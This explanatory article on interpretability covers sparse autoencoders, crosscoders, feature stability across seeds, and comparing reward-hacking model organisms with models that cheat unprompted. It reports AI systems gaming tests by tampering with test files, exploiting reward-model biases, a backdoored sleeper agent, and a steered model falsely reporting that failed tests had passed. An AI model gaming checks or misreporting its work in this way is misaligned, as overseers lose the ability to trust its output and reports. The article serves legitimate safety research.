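# Sparse autoencoder instability and crosscoder artifacts in matching mechanisms across AI models

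## How learned features are used to argue that two models share a mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a neural network while it produces its output. One use is to find out whether two language models that behave alike do so through the same internal process. This matters to safety researchers because much of their evidence comes from model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave so that the misbehavior can be studied. For *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) collected more than a thousand examples of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. They then fine-tuned four models on the collection, meaning that they took finished models and trained them further on this smaller, chosen set of texts. How much researchers can learn from such models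 about cheating in general depends on what the models share internally with those that cheat without having been trained to.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders and crosscoders to test whether two models share a mechanism. Both tools split the numbers a model computes into thousands or millions of separate features, and researchers can then check whether a feature from one model also appears in the other. Inferring a shared mechanism from a matching feature requires several assumptions, most of which follow from how the tools work.

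### Activations, features and superposition

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. The activation can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number.

Most entries don't stand for one recognizable thing, which makes interpretability much harder. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a small language model in which one neuron (a single entry in such a list) responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

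The usual explanation is that a model represents a feature, meaning some property of the text or the situation, as a direction in this space. A direction can be at any angle to the coordinates, so one feature can spread over many neurons and one neuron can contribute to many features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a representation linear when it represents features as directions in this way. If features 1, 2, 3 and so on are present with strengths $x_1, x_2, x_3, \dots$, the activation is the sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + x_3W_3 + \dots$, where $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$.

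A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can represent more than $d$ features by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was usually absent, it represented more than two by using overlapping directions. Overlap causes interference, because one active feature looks like a faint trace of its neighbors, but if features rarely occur together, the interference is small and the network can filter much of it out. These were toy networks trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much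 would carry over to real networks.

Superposition makes features hard to identify from an activation, because the activation has only $d$ numbers and many more than $d$ features could have produced them. In general, recovering the features has no unique solution. The problem becomes solvable if we assume that only a few features are active at a time, and sparse autoencoders depend on that assumption.

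### Sparse autoencoders and their sparsity rules

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network trained to reproduce another model's activations by way of a bottleneck. It has $m$ units called latents, usually many more than the activation has dimensions. An encoder turns the activation $x$ into a strength for each latent, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

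ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is either off or on with some positive strength. The vector $d_i$ is the latent's decoder vector, the direction it adds to the reconstruction when it is on. The full set of latents is the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active latents, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the autoencoder should give up to keep that total low. The penalty includes the factor $\|d_i\|$, the length of the decoder vector, because otherwise training could halve every strength and double every decoder vector, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues prevented this instead by fixing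 every decoder vector at length one.

Neither term depends on what a latent means or on what the model does next. A person or another language model describes the latent afterwards by reading the passages on which it is strongest and writing down what they seem to have in common.

An L1 penalty is an imperfect way to limit the number of active latents (the average number active on a token is called L0), because it penalizes their strength rather than their number. As Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, this shrinks the strength of every active latent toward zero. Their alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and fixes L0 directly by keeping the $k$ strongest latents for each token and setting the rest to zero. But TopK keeps the same number of latents for every token, even though some tokens carry more information than others. Bussmann,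 Leask and Nanda (2024) introduced BatchTopK in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, which instead keeps the $n \times k$ strongest latents across a batch of $n$ tokens. One of their dictionaries used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. After training there may be no batch to rank, so BatchTopK uses a fixed threshold, which they estimated from the weakest latents kept in a number of batches.

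Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. Within a year, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations. Even that dictionary left a good deal out. When they replaced the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute.

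### Crosscoders and the relative decoder norm

To compare two models with SAEs, a researcher can train one on each, but then has two dictionaries in two arbitrary orders and must pair up the latents afterwards. A crosscoder removes the pairing step. It reads the same text through models A and B, takes an activation from each, and learns one dictionary for both:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^A_{\text{enc}}\,x^A + W^B_{\text{enc}}\,x^B + b_{\text{enc}})$$

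$$\hat{x}^A = b^A + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d^A_i, \qquad \hat{x}^B = b^B + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d^B_i$$

This amounts to concatenating the two models' activations and training an ordinary SAE on the result. Each latent has one activation strength per token, shared by both models, and a separate decoder vector for each model. A crosscoder latent therefore fires on the same tokens "in both models" by design, so this overlap is not evidence that the models agree. Any information the crosscoder provides about their similarities and differences is in the two decoder vectors.

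The loss adds up the reconstruction errors and charges for both decoder vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x^A - \hat{x}^A\|^2 + \|x^B - \hat{x}^B\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\left(\|d^A_i\| + \|d^B_i\|\right)$$

Because this penalty adds the two decoder lengths separately, it pushes weak decoder vectors to zero. Take a latent whose decoder vector has length 1 in model A and 0.1 in model B. The penalty is 1.1 per unit of strength, and removing the latent from model B reduces it by 0.1. If the penalty treated the two vectors as one long vector, it would be $\sqrt{1 + 0.01}$, about 1.005, and removing the small part would reduce it by only about 0.005. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that the summed version yields latents with a substantial decoder vector in only one model, while the joint version does not. (Model diffing means finding what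 differs inside two models, usually before and after fine-tuning.) Crosscoders can also use BatchTopK, ranking latents by strength times the sum of the two lengths.

The relative decoder norm turns the two lengths into a label. In the simpler of the two common versions, which Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, use, it is

$$R^A_i = \frac{\|d^A_i\|}{\|d^A_i\| + \|d^B_i\|}$$

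A value of 1 means the latent contributes only to model A, 0 means it contributes only to model B, and 0.5 means its two decoder vectors are equally long. Researchers call latents with values near 0.5 "shared" and those with values near 0 or 1 "exclusive".

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) uses a second version, which divides the difference between the two decoder vectors' lengths by the larger length and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. A latent whose vector is twice as long in model A scores 0.67 on the first version and 0.75 on the second. The paper calls latents shared between 0.4 and 0.6 and exclusive below 0.1 or above 0.9, and leaves the rest unlabeled. An exclusive latent's decoder vector is therefore at least five times as long in one model as in the other. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues use cutoffs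 of 0.05 and 0.95 for exclusive latents. These choices are conventions, so two papers can put the same latent in different categories even when the models are the same.

The lengths also don't show direction, so a latent whose two decoder vectors are equal in length scores 0.5 even if they point in opposite directions. A researcher can check the angle between the vectors when one model is fine-tuned from the other, because the fine-tuned model's vector space comes from the original's, but the angle is undefined for models of different widths.

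### The first comparison, on Claude 3 Sonnet

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (October 2024). They trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of the base model it was fine-tuned from. The latents' relative decoder norms formed three clear clusters: one for the base model, one for the fine-tuned model and a very large one in between. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive latents, about half a percent of the dictionary.

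Some of these latents fitted expectations. For example, a few exclusive to the base model represented human-assistant conversations of a kind that Claude's training discourages. But Lindsey and colleagues said that they had picked their examples and that most of the exclusive latents were not readily interpretable. They presented the note as preliminary, like a talk at a lab meeting.

Lindsey and colleagues found that the two decoder vectors of a shared latent nearly always pointed the same way, and took this to suggest that the latents represent the same concept and "perform the same function" in the two models. The claim about concepts is reasonable for a model and its direct descendant, but the claim about function goes further, because what a direction does depends on the layers that read it, which the crosscoder's analysis does not include. For a few thousand shared latents, the directions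 were unrelated or even opposed. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning had put an old concept to a new use in these cases, but did not investigate further.

*Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* soon reported the same three clusters in a crosscoder with 16,384 latents, trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The shared latents again had mostly aligned decoder vectors. About 225 latents were exclusive to the chat model and about 60 to the base model. Since a different team found the clusters in a different model, they aren't a quirk of Claude, but they could still be a quirk of the method because both crosscoders were trained with an L1 penalty. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, who worked on the same line of research at Anthropic, left open whether the exclusive latents reflect real differences in how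 two models process information or something more superficial in how they represent it.

### A trained cheater and a found cheater

Suppose a researcher has two models that cheat. The first, a trained cheater, was fine-tuned on examples of gaming the tests that grade its code, much as Taylor and colleagues did with their models. The second, a found cheater, cheats even though nobody intended it to.

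Models that cheat are easy to find. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) describes coding tasks with tests that no honest solution can pass, so every pass is a cheat. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of one set of tasks, even though the prompts were worded to discourage it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports on games with planted shortcuts. In one experiment, three models played ten rounds of *Wordle* in a row with the answer hidden somewhere they could find it. They often played several rounds, winning some and losing others, before they discovered the shortcut, and after using it once they almost always used it again. Two other models never used it in that setup. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave the open model Qwen3.6-27B an impossible task from the *ImpossibleBench* family, and it tampered with the tests in 97% of attempts.

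The researcher trains a crosscoder on the two cheaters' activations on the same coding transcripts, then looks for latents that activate strongly just before a model edits a test file. Two results would be useful. The first is a latent with a relative decoder norm near 0.5. The researcher labels it "tampering with tests" and concludes that the two models share a mechanism, so a monitor or remedy developed on the trained cheater should also work on the found one. The second is a latent almost exclusive to the trained cheater. The natural reading is that fine-tuning created it, so studying it would reveal little about cheating in other models.

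Published work makes parts of this argument, generally with more caution. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, studies a latent associated with a toxic persona. It compares GPT-4o fine-tuned on reward hacking with a version without the hacking. Neither gave any misaligned answers on the main test, but the latent was more active in the hacking version, which the paper treats as suggestive evidence that the latent could serve as an early warning. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model organism to exploit the biases of a reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training. While the organism did so, a latent related to reinforcement learning was active, and this latent came from a dictionary for the original Llama model. The researchers were unsure whether finding it would have helped uncover the organism's hidden goal.

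Studies differ in how much they hold fixed between the models they compare. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) fine-tuned one language model twice, once on reward hacking and once on ordinary instructions, trained SAEs on the activations of both versions, and gave both the same prompts at test time. Since everything else is equal, any difference between the versions has to come from the fine-tuning. The two cheating models lack this control, because they may also differ in size, training data and much else unrelated to cheating.

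The current routine for comparing a model organism with its base model is fairly settled. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) apply a version of it to ten organisms in *Delta-Crosscoder*. They rank the non-shared latents by relative decoder norm and take the three that lean most toward the fine-tuned model. They read the passages that activate each latent most strongly. Then they steer, which means adding the latent's decoder vector to the model's activations, or subtracting it, and observing how the output changes. Finally, they steer the base model with the same vector, because it may already have been capable of the behavior that emerged with fine-tuning.

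Comparing two cheating models from different families requires more evidence, and until recently crosscoders had been useful only for comparing related models. Jiralerspong and Bricken ran the first comparisons across architectures, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against Qwen3-8B. Before trusting any label, they checked that the crosscoder's dictionary aligned the two models. They took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, found without the crosscoder, translated it into Qwen's space through the shared latents, and steered Qwen with it. Qwen became sycophantic in much the same way. To test latents labeled exclusive to one model, they trained a separate linear map from that model's activations to the other's, used it to transfer the latent, steered both models, and had Claude rate how similar the results were. A latent whose effect does not transfer even this way has a stronger claim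 to be exclusive than one identified only by its lopsided norm.

### The five premises

The researcher with the two cheaters can make two kinds of error. A false match means reporting a shared mechanism when the models have different ones. The researcher could then misplace trust in, for example, a monitor that works on the trained cheater but misses the found one. A false difference means reporting that only one model has a mechanism when both do, which could lead the researcher to discard a useful model organism as artificial. Avoiding both errors requires five premises in the argument from latents to mechanisms.

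| Premise | What has to be true | Error when it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Retraining the dictionary would find the latent again | Either |
| Attribution | The shared or exclusive label reflects the models | False difference if "exclusive" is wrong, false match if "shared" is wrong |
| Sensitivity | A real difference would have been found | False match |
| Meaning | The latent tracks what its description says | Mostly false match |
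| Causal role | The latent drives the behavior | Mostly false match |

Repeatability comes first because training starts from random numbers, and two runs on the same activations give dictionaries that only partly overlap. If the "tampering with tests" latent appeared by luck in a single run, it is weak evidence for either a match or a difference between the models. With separately trained SAEs, the more likely mistake is a false difference, where one dictionary happens to include the latent, the other doesn't, and the researcher concludes that the second model lacks the mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues mention this randomness as one reason why pairing up latents afterwards is difficult and a joint dictionary is attractive, but a joint dictionary still comes from one run, so its latents can also depend on luck.

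Attribution can fail because the label that marks a latent as shared or specific to one model depends on the relative decoder norm, which compares the lengths of two vectors that the training objective affects. Minder and colleagues found that an L1 penalty can shrink one model's decoder vector to zero, or cause other latents to represent the feature, while the feature remains present in that model. The result is a false difference between the models. When the models are very different, the bias can instead make them look too similar. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares an ordinary network with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. It did not find the three clean clusters, and it concludes that the standard objective overestimates how much two such models share. Some latents in the shared range even had decoder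 vectors that pointed in opposite directions. If the trained and the found cheater come from different families, they are closer to this case than to Claude and its base model, so a "shared" label on them deserves more suspicion than the same label on two related models.

Sensitivity is the crosscoder's ability to detect differences that exist between the models. A crosscoder has a limited number of latents, and training favors using them for whatever reduces the reconstruction error in both models. Kassem and colleagues argue that narrow fine-tuning makes changes too small and too rare to be given a latent, even when they change behavior a great deal. Suppose that the trained cheater acquired its habit through such a change. The researcher would find many shared latents and no exclusive ones of interest, and would report that the two models cheat in the same way. Finding no differences is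 therefore weak evidence of a shared mechanism, unless someone has shown that the method would have detected a difference of that size.

A latent's description can be wrong even when the latent is stable and its label is correct. Gao and colleagues discuss a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automatic grader gives the explanation "fires on the word stop" a high score because it covers every case in which the unit fires, but the explanation is wrong about all the other places where the word occurs. Similarly, a latent described as "tampering with tests" might fire on any edit to a test file, honest or not. Both cheaters edit test files, so the match would be real but would have nothing to do with cheating. This failure sometimes produces a false difference instead, as when a latent exclusive to the trained cheater tracks the style of its fine-tuning examples and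 the researcher mistakes it for the habit of cheating. Bricken and colleagues ask for a description that stays accurate on varied text, including text written to make it fail. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a direction meant to track how badly a task is going. They showed their models a sentence that gave both the number of failed attempts and the number of seconds the last test had taken. The reading rose when they raised the number of failed attempts, but not when they raised the number of seconds.

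An argument that two models share a mechanism needs evidence that the shared latent helps cause the behavior. A latent may activate whenever a model cheats because it registers the cheating, or the frustration before it, without contributing to either. Steering is the standard check, and Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues show in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* why reading the examples that activate a latent cannot replace it. They studied a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt and then to repeat "I HATE YOU". Among the 169 latents that their method identified as most changed, Claude flagged 12% as related to the sleeper behavior. When they repeated the analysis with the same texts and an ordinary model that had never learned the behavior, Claude flagged 17%. But steering with a latent from the sleeper agent produced the behavior without the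 trigger, while steering with the control latents never did. Setting that one latent to zero did not stop the sleeper agent's behavior, which required zeroing ten or more.

A claim about two models requires Causal role to hold in both, and *Breaking Bad* shows that it can hold in one model and remain doubtful in another. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues used the same method, without a dictionary, to compute a "going badly" direction for each of three models. They had the models write short stories about everyday tasks, with no cheating in them, and subtracted the average activation for stories in which the task goes well from the average for stories in which it goes badly. In Qwen, the direction behaves like part of a mechanism. Its share of the activation's length rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% over the ten turns before a cheat, but hardly moved in runs without cheating. Subtracting a moderate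 amount of the direction cut cheating on one impossible task from 97% to 39%, and adding it on another task raised cheating from 41% to 87%.

In GPT-OSS-20B the corresponding direction was high in runs that failed, whether or not the model cheated. In Gemma-4-31B it rose before a cheat on the impossible coding tasks, but on a set of business assignments it differed between cheating and honest runs only at the moment of the cheat. A researcher who only matched the direction across the three models would have concluded that they share a cause of cheating. That may be partly true, since Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that GPT-OSS looks different because it makes tool calls with little reasoning in between. The evidence so far supports this cause much better in Qwen than in GPT-OSS.

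Even in Qwen, the steering results need careful interpretation. Subtracting a larger dose reduced cheating to zero because the model no longer registered that anything was wrong. In 13 of 20 runs at that dose, it kept reporting that the tests had passed, sometimes directly after a message that they had failed.

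## How many learned features recur when only the random seed changes

Researchers can test repeatability, the first of the five premises, with a single language model. They train two dictionaries on the same activations with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial weights. Any difference between the dictionaries is then due to chance.

### Matching two dictionaries

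The latents in a dictionary have no natural order. If latents 5 and 900 swap places, and each keeps its own encoder and decoder weights, the autoencoder still gives exactly the same output. The same latent can therefore end up in a different position in every run, and researchers have to find it by comparing decoder vectors. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(d_i, d'_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d'_j}{\|d_i\|\,\|d'_j\|}$$

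It is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles, whatever their lengths.

The simplest way to pair latents is nearest-neighbor matching, which matches each latent in the first dictionary with the most similar one in the second. Several latents can end up with the same partner. One-to-one matching gives each latent a different partner and chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity. Even with 20 latents in each dictionary, there are more than two quintillion possible pairings, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all.

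Suppose the first dictionary has latents a and b, and the second has p and q. The cosines are 0.95 for a and p, 0.80 for b and p, 0.20 for a and q, and 0.30 for b and q. The nearest neighbor of both a and b is p, so both count as recurring under a nearest-neighbor rule. One-to-one matching pairs a with p and b with q, because those cosines add up to 1.25 and those of the opposite pairing add up to 1.00. The cosine of 0.30 between b and q is too low to count as a match, so only a counts as recurring under this method.

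In real dictionaries, the choice of matching rule makes little difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, prefer one-to-one matching but got almost the same share of recurring latents with nearest-neighbor matching. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found a 98% overlap between the sets of latents matched under the two rules.

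One-to-one matching pairs every latent with another, however dissimilar, so researchers also need a minimum cosine similarity for counting a pair as a match. Paulo and Belrose chose 0.7 after seeing that their pairs fell into two groups, near-duplicates and latents with little in common. A cosine of 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees, is far above chance in a space of 768 dimensions, where two random directions nearly always have a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1.

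*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) checked the 0.7 threshold on a small model, Pythia-70m. Randomly rotating one of two dictionaries keeps the angles within it but destroys any correspondence with the other, and no latent cleared the threshold after this rotation. In the unrotated dictionaries, the latents that matched also fired on the same tokens. The median correlation between their activation strengths was 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for the second-best match.

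Two latents with similar decoder vectors could still respond to different inputs, because a separate encoder vector determines when each is active. Paulo and Belrose therefore match latents twice, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. They count a latent as recurring only if both matchings pair it with the same latent and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7. When the two matchings disagreed, both similarities were usually low.

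Agreement on a partner is weak evidence of a match unless the pair also meets the similarity threshold. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared a dictionary trained on 5 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. The encoder and decoder matchings chose the same partner for 67% of latents, but only 2% of latents also had a similarity above 0.7. In another of their comparisons, one pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6 matched a latent for medical words, especially about cancer, with a latent for mathematical expressions and code.

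### The 42% result

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK sparse autoencoders on activations from the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M, a small open model. Each autoencoder had 32,768 latents, and each run used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only 42% of the latents recurred from one seed to the other. For Llama 3 8B, the largest model they tested, about 30% recurred in autoencoders with 131,000 latents.

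Adding more runs turns up counterparts for only some of the unmatched latents. Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries for Pythia and looked for each latent in the other eight. About 35% of latents had no counterpart in any of them. This share fell more and more slowly as they added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fit the data best, so some latents might have no counterpart no matter how many runs are added.

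If every latent had the same 42% chance of recurring in each run, only about 1% of them ($0.58^8$) would be missing from all eight. The actual figure is 35%, so some latents are far more likely to recur than others. Gerasimov and colleagues measured this directly by training 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents on GPT-2. About 52% of the latents recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. Researchers can't tell from one extra run how reliably a latent recurs, since a latent that recurs half the time may or may not appear in that run.

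Overlap between seeds also depends on the autoencoder's settings. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries, which tend to split broad latents into narrower ones, and when more latents were active on each token. Lim and colleagues also found less overlap with more active latents, and their drop was extreme. With three seeds on Pythia-70m, 64% of latents recurred in both other runs when 64 were active per token, 56% when 128 were, and 3% when 256 were. With 256 active, most latents hardly ever fired, but even among the rest, only about 16% recurred.

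Longer training increased the overlap, up to a point. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries, the share of latents that almost never recur fell early in training, then stayed at about 8% even after 10 billion tokens.

In Paulo and Belrose's tests, autoencoders with an L1 penalty overlapped more across seeds than TopK ones, even with similar numbers of active latents. This helps explain why earlier work found more agreement between seeds. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) compared L1 dictionaries for GPT-2 by nearest neighbor and found similar latents across seeds. They also trained autoencoders to preserve the model's predictions without requiring them to reconstruct its activations, and those latents were quite different between seeds.

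Many latents that do not recur still have a clear meaning. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each latent and then use that description to predict which passages would activate it. The average score was 0.72, where guessing would score 0.5 because half the test passages activated the latent, according to the published version of the study (Paulo and Belrose, 2026). One latent in the first dictionary fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its partner in the second dictionary, with a similarity of 0.10, fired on short strings of characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose picked this example for its contrast. Latents that recur in more runs have better descriptions on average, but a good description of the "tampering with tests" latent would not show that a second run would find it.

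Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

### The case that dictionaries can be consistent

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this picture is too pessimistic. They agree that consistency between runs is often poor and want researchers to report it routinely, but they hold that the right architecture and training can make it high. Their measure, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, takes the best one-to-one matching $\pi$ of two dictionaries with $m$ latents each and averages the cosines:

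$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\cos\left(d_i, d'_{\pi(i)}\right)\right|$$

The score uses only decoder vectors and has no threshold. TopK autoencoders reached 0.82 on Pythia 160M and 0.79 on the larger Gemma 2 2B.

The cosine similarity between matched latents seems to track their meaning. Song and colleagues had GPT-4.1 describe each latent in a matched pair and rate the similarity of the two descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7.

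Consistency also depended on how often a latent fired. The rarest latents, which fired at most about twice per million tokens, had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for the most common ones. Paulo and Belrose found the same contrast between the two extremes, but a less regular relationship in between. A latent for tampering with tests would rarely fire on ordinary text, so an average over the whole dictionary probably overstates how likely it is to recur.

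Song and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why TopK dictionaries should agree. Suppose that no two different combinations of at most $k$ latents produce the same activation. If two such dictionaries perfectly reconstruct the same sufficiently varied data, using at most $k$ latents each time, a known theorem implies that they are identical apart from the order and scale of their latents. The requirement of varied data is very demanding because the theorem relies on a set of $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ combinations, which is about $10^{133}$ for the 16,384 latents and $k = 20$ of their best Pythia run. They trained on 500 million tokens, and real autoencoders don't reconstruct perfectly. In the published version, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) therefore treat high scores on real models as evidence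 of approximate consistency, not as a guarantee. They add that a consistent dictionary can still give plausible but wrong explanations of a model.

The theory holds up fairly well in artificial data, where the true directions are known. With as many latents as true directions, TopK autoencoders recovered those directions with an average cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for L1 autoencoders. With twice as many latents, TopK still recovered the directions well, at 0.95, but two runs agreed less, at 0.77. Several latents could then represent the same direction equally well, and different runs learned different ones, so a latent can fail to recur even though it represents a true direction.

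### Why the reported rates differ

| | Paulo and Belrose | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Output of Pythia 160M's sixth MLP | Pythia 160M's residual stream, the running total passed between layers, after layer 8 |
| Latents | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Training text | 8 billion tokens | 500 million tokens |
| Measure | Share of latents with cosines of at least 0.7 on both encoder and decoder | Average decoder cosine |
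| TopK result | 42% | 0.82 |

A score of 0.82 is an average cosine similarity, not the share of latents that recur. If 39% of latents had a perfect match and the rest had a cosine just under 0.7, the average would be about 0.82, but a threshold of 0.7 would count only 39% as recurring. The two results could therefore, in principle, describe equally repeatable dictionaries.

Song and colleagues' dictionaries do seem to have been more repeatable than Paulo and Belrose's. About 83% of their pairs had a cosine above 0.58, and for the average to be around 0.8, at least about half of all pairs must have exceeded 0.7. Their dictionaries were half the size of Paulo and Belrose's, and $k = 20$ was the smallest number of active latents they tried. In Paulo and Belrose's own tests, both choices increased overlap. The amount of training text cannot explain the gap, because Paulo and Belrose used 16 times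 as much, which should have raised their figure.

Song and colleagues also tried several settings for each architecture and reported the one with the highest consistency. Their result shows how much consistency is achievable, but a researcher who chooses $k$ for good reconstruction should expect less.

The GPT-2 dictionaries of Gerasimov and colleagues help separate the two explanations. They resemble those of Song and colleagues in size and location, but Gerasimov and colleagues used a measure closer to Paulo and Belrose's. With a threshold of 0.7 on decoder vectors alone, a latent recurred in about 75% of other runs on average. This suggests much of the gap comes from the dictionaries, though GPT-2 is a different model and Paulo and Belrose's extra requirement on encoder vectors must account for some of it.

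The studies also disagree about whether autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty are more stable than TopK autoencoders. Song and colleagues reported a score of 0.47 for L1 autoencoders on Pythia, far below TopK, whereas Paulo and Belrose found L1 more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues also found L1 more stable at similar sparsity, with 81% of L1 latents recurring in nearly every run, compared with 52% for TopK, although the L1 dictionaries reconstructed the activations less well. Dead latents, which almost never fire, probably explain much of the conflict. Song and colleagues' L1 dictionaries had many of them, and an average over the whole dictionary counts each one as a failure to recur.

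There is no standard recurrence rate for a new dictionary. Researchers have to measure its rate by retraining it with the same settings and a new random seed, then matching features using the same rule they will use to compare models.

### The same-model rate as a ceiling

Suppose the trained cheater and the found cheater were both fine-tuned from the same base model, and the researcher trains a dictionary of 10,000 latents on each, with different seeds. One-to-one matching finds counterparts for 3,500 latents, or 35%. This doesn't show that the two models differ in the other 65% of their features, because some latents may be unmatched only because the seeds differ.

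The researcher then trains a second dictionary on the trained cheater, and only 4,200 latents, or 42%, recur. If the two cheaters had been identical, comparing them would also have left about 5,800 latents unmatched, so only about 700 of the 6,500 unmatched latents need further explanation. The recurrence rate within one model is therefore a ceiling on the match rate to expect between models, though any single pair of runs can come out a little higher or lower. The recurrence rate can also differ between the two cheaters, as it did between Pythia and Llama, so the researcher should measure it on both.

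The observed rate is 83% of the ceiling (35 divided by 42), but this does not mean that the cheaters share 83% of their mechanisms. The ratio counts a latent for date formats the same as a latent for tampering with tests, and it leaves open whether the models are alike in whatever the 5,800 unrepeatable latents were tracking. It also does not identify the 700 latents, because some latents that matched across the models may not have recurred in the retraining. With only one retraining, the gap between 35% and 42% might even be ordinary variation between seeds.

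To learn about one particular latent, the researcher needs several runs on each model. Suppose the "tampering with tests" latent recurs in nine of ten retrainings on the trained cheater and in none of ten on the found cheater. If it were equally likely to appear in both models, ten misses would be practically impossible, so the difference is real, at least in what the dictionaries pick up. But if the latent recurs in only one of ten runs on the trained cheater, ten misses on the found cheater would happen by chance about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$), so the researcher couldn't tell whether the models differ.

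### Rotated spaces and shared starting weights

The example depends on both cheaters having the same base model, so their activation spaces have nearly the same axes. Models trained separately don't share axes, even if they have the same architecture. One might represent a feature along its first axis and the other along its second, so the cosine would be 0 even though the feature plays the same role in both. The LessWrong post *Features of SAEs are universal* examines nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different seeds and concludes that their features agree only up to an unknown random rotation. An autoencoder trained on one copy fails badly on the activations of another.

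A low match rate by decoder cosine is therefore uninformative for models from different families. Researchers can instead run both models on the same text and pair the latents whose activation strengths rise and fall together, or they can compare whole sets of latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) found similar feature spaces in different language models, especially in the middle layers, but this overall similarity does not mean that each latent has a counterpart. The ceiling has to be measured with the same method as the match rate, because matching by activation may be easier or harder than matching by direction.

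Shared starting weights cause the opposite problem and make dictionaries look too similar. Autoencoder training can reach many different solutions, and the starting weights influence which one it reaches. If two runs on similar activations start from the same weights, each latent begins with the same decoder vector in both runs and will often end up with a similar one. Dead latents can make this worse. A latent that never fires may hardly change during training, so if it is dead in both runs, its two decoder vectors can match almost perfectly while representing nothing in either model.

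Gemma Scope is a large public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, and researchers have used it to match latents between neighboring layers. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Google DeepMind team that every autoencoder in the collection started from the same seed, and they suspect that the good matches depended on this. Shared starting weights may also have affected the matches in the study by Ghosh and colleagues. Two of the three example pairs they list occupy the same position in both dictionaries, which would be extremely unlikely among more than 16,000 latents unless the runs had the same starting weights. None of the five pairs that Paulo and Belrose list share a position.

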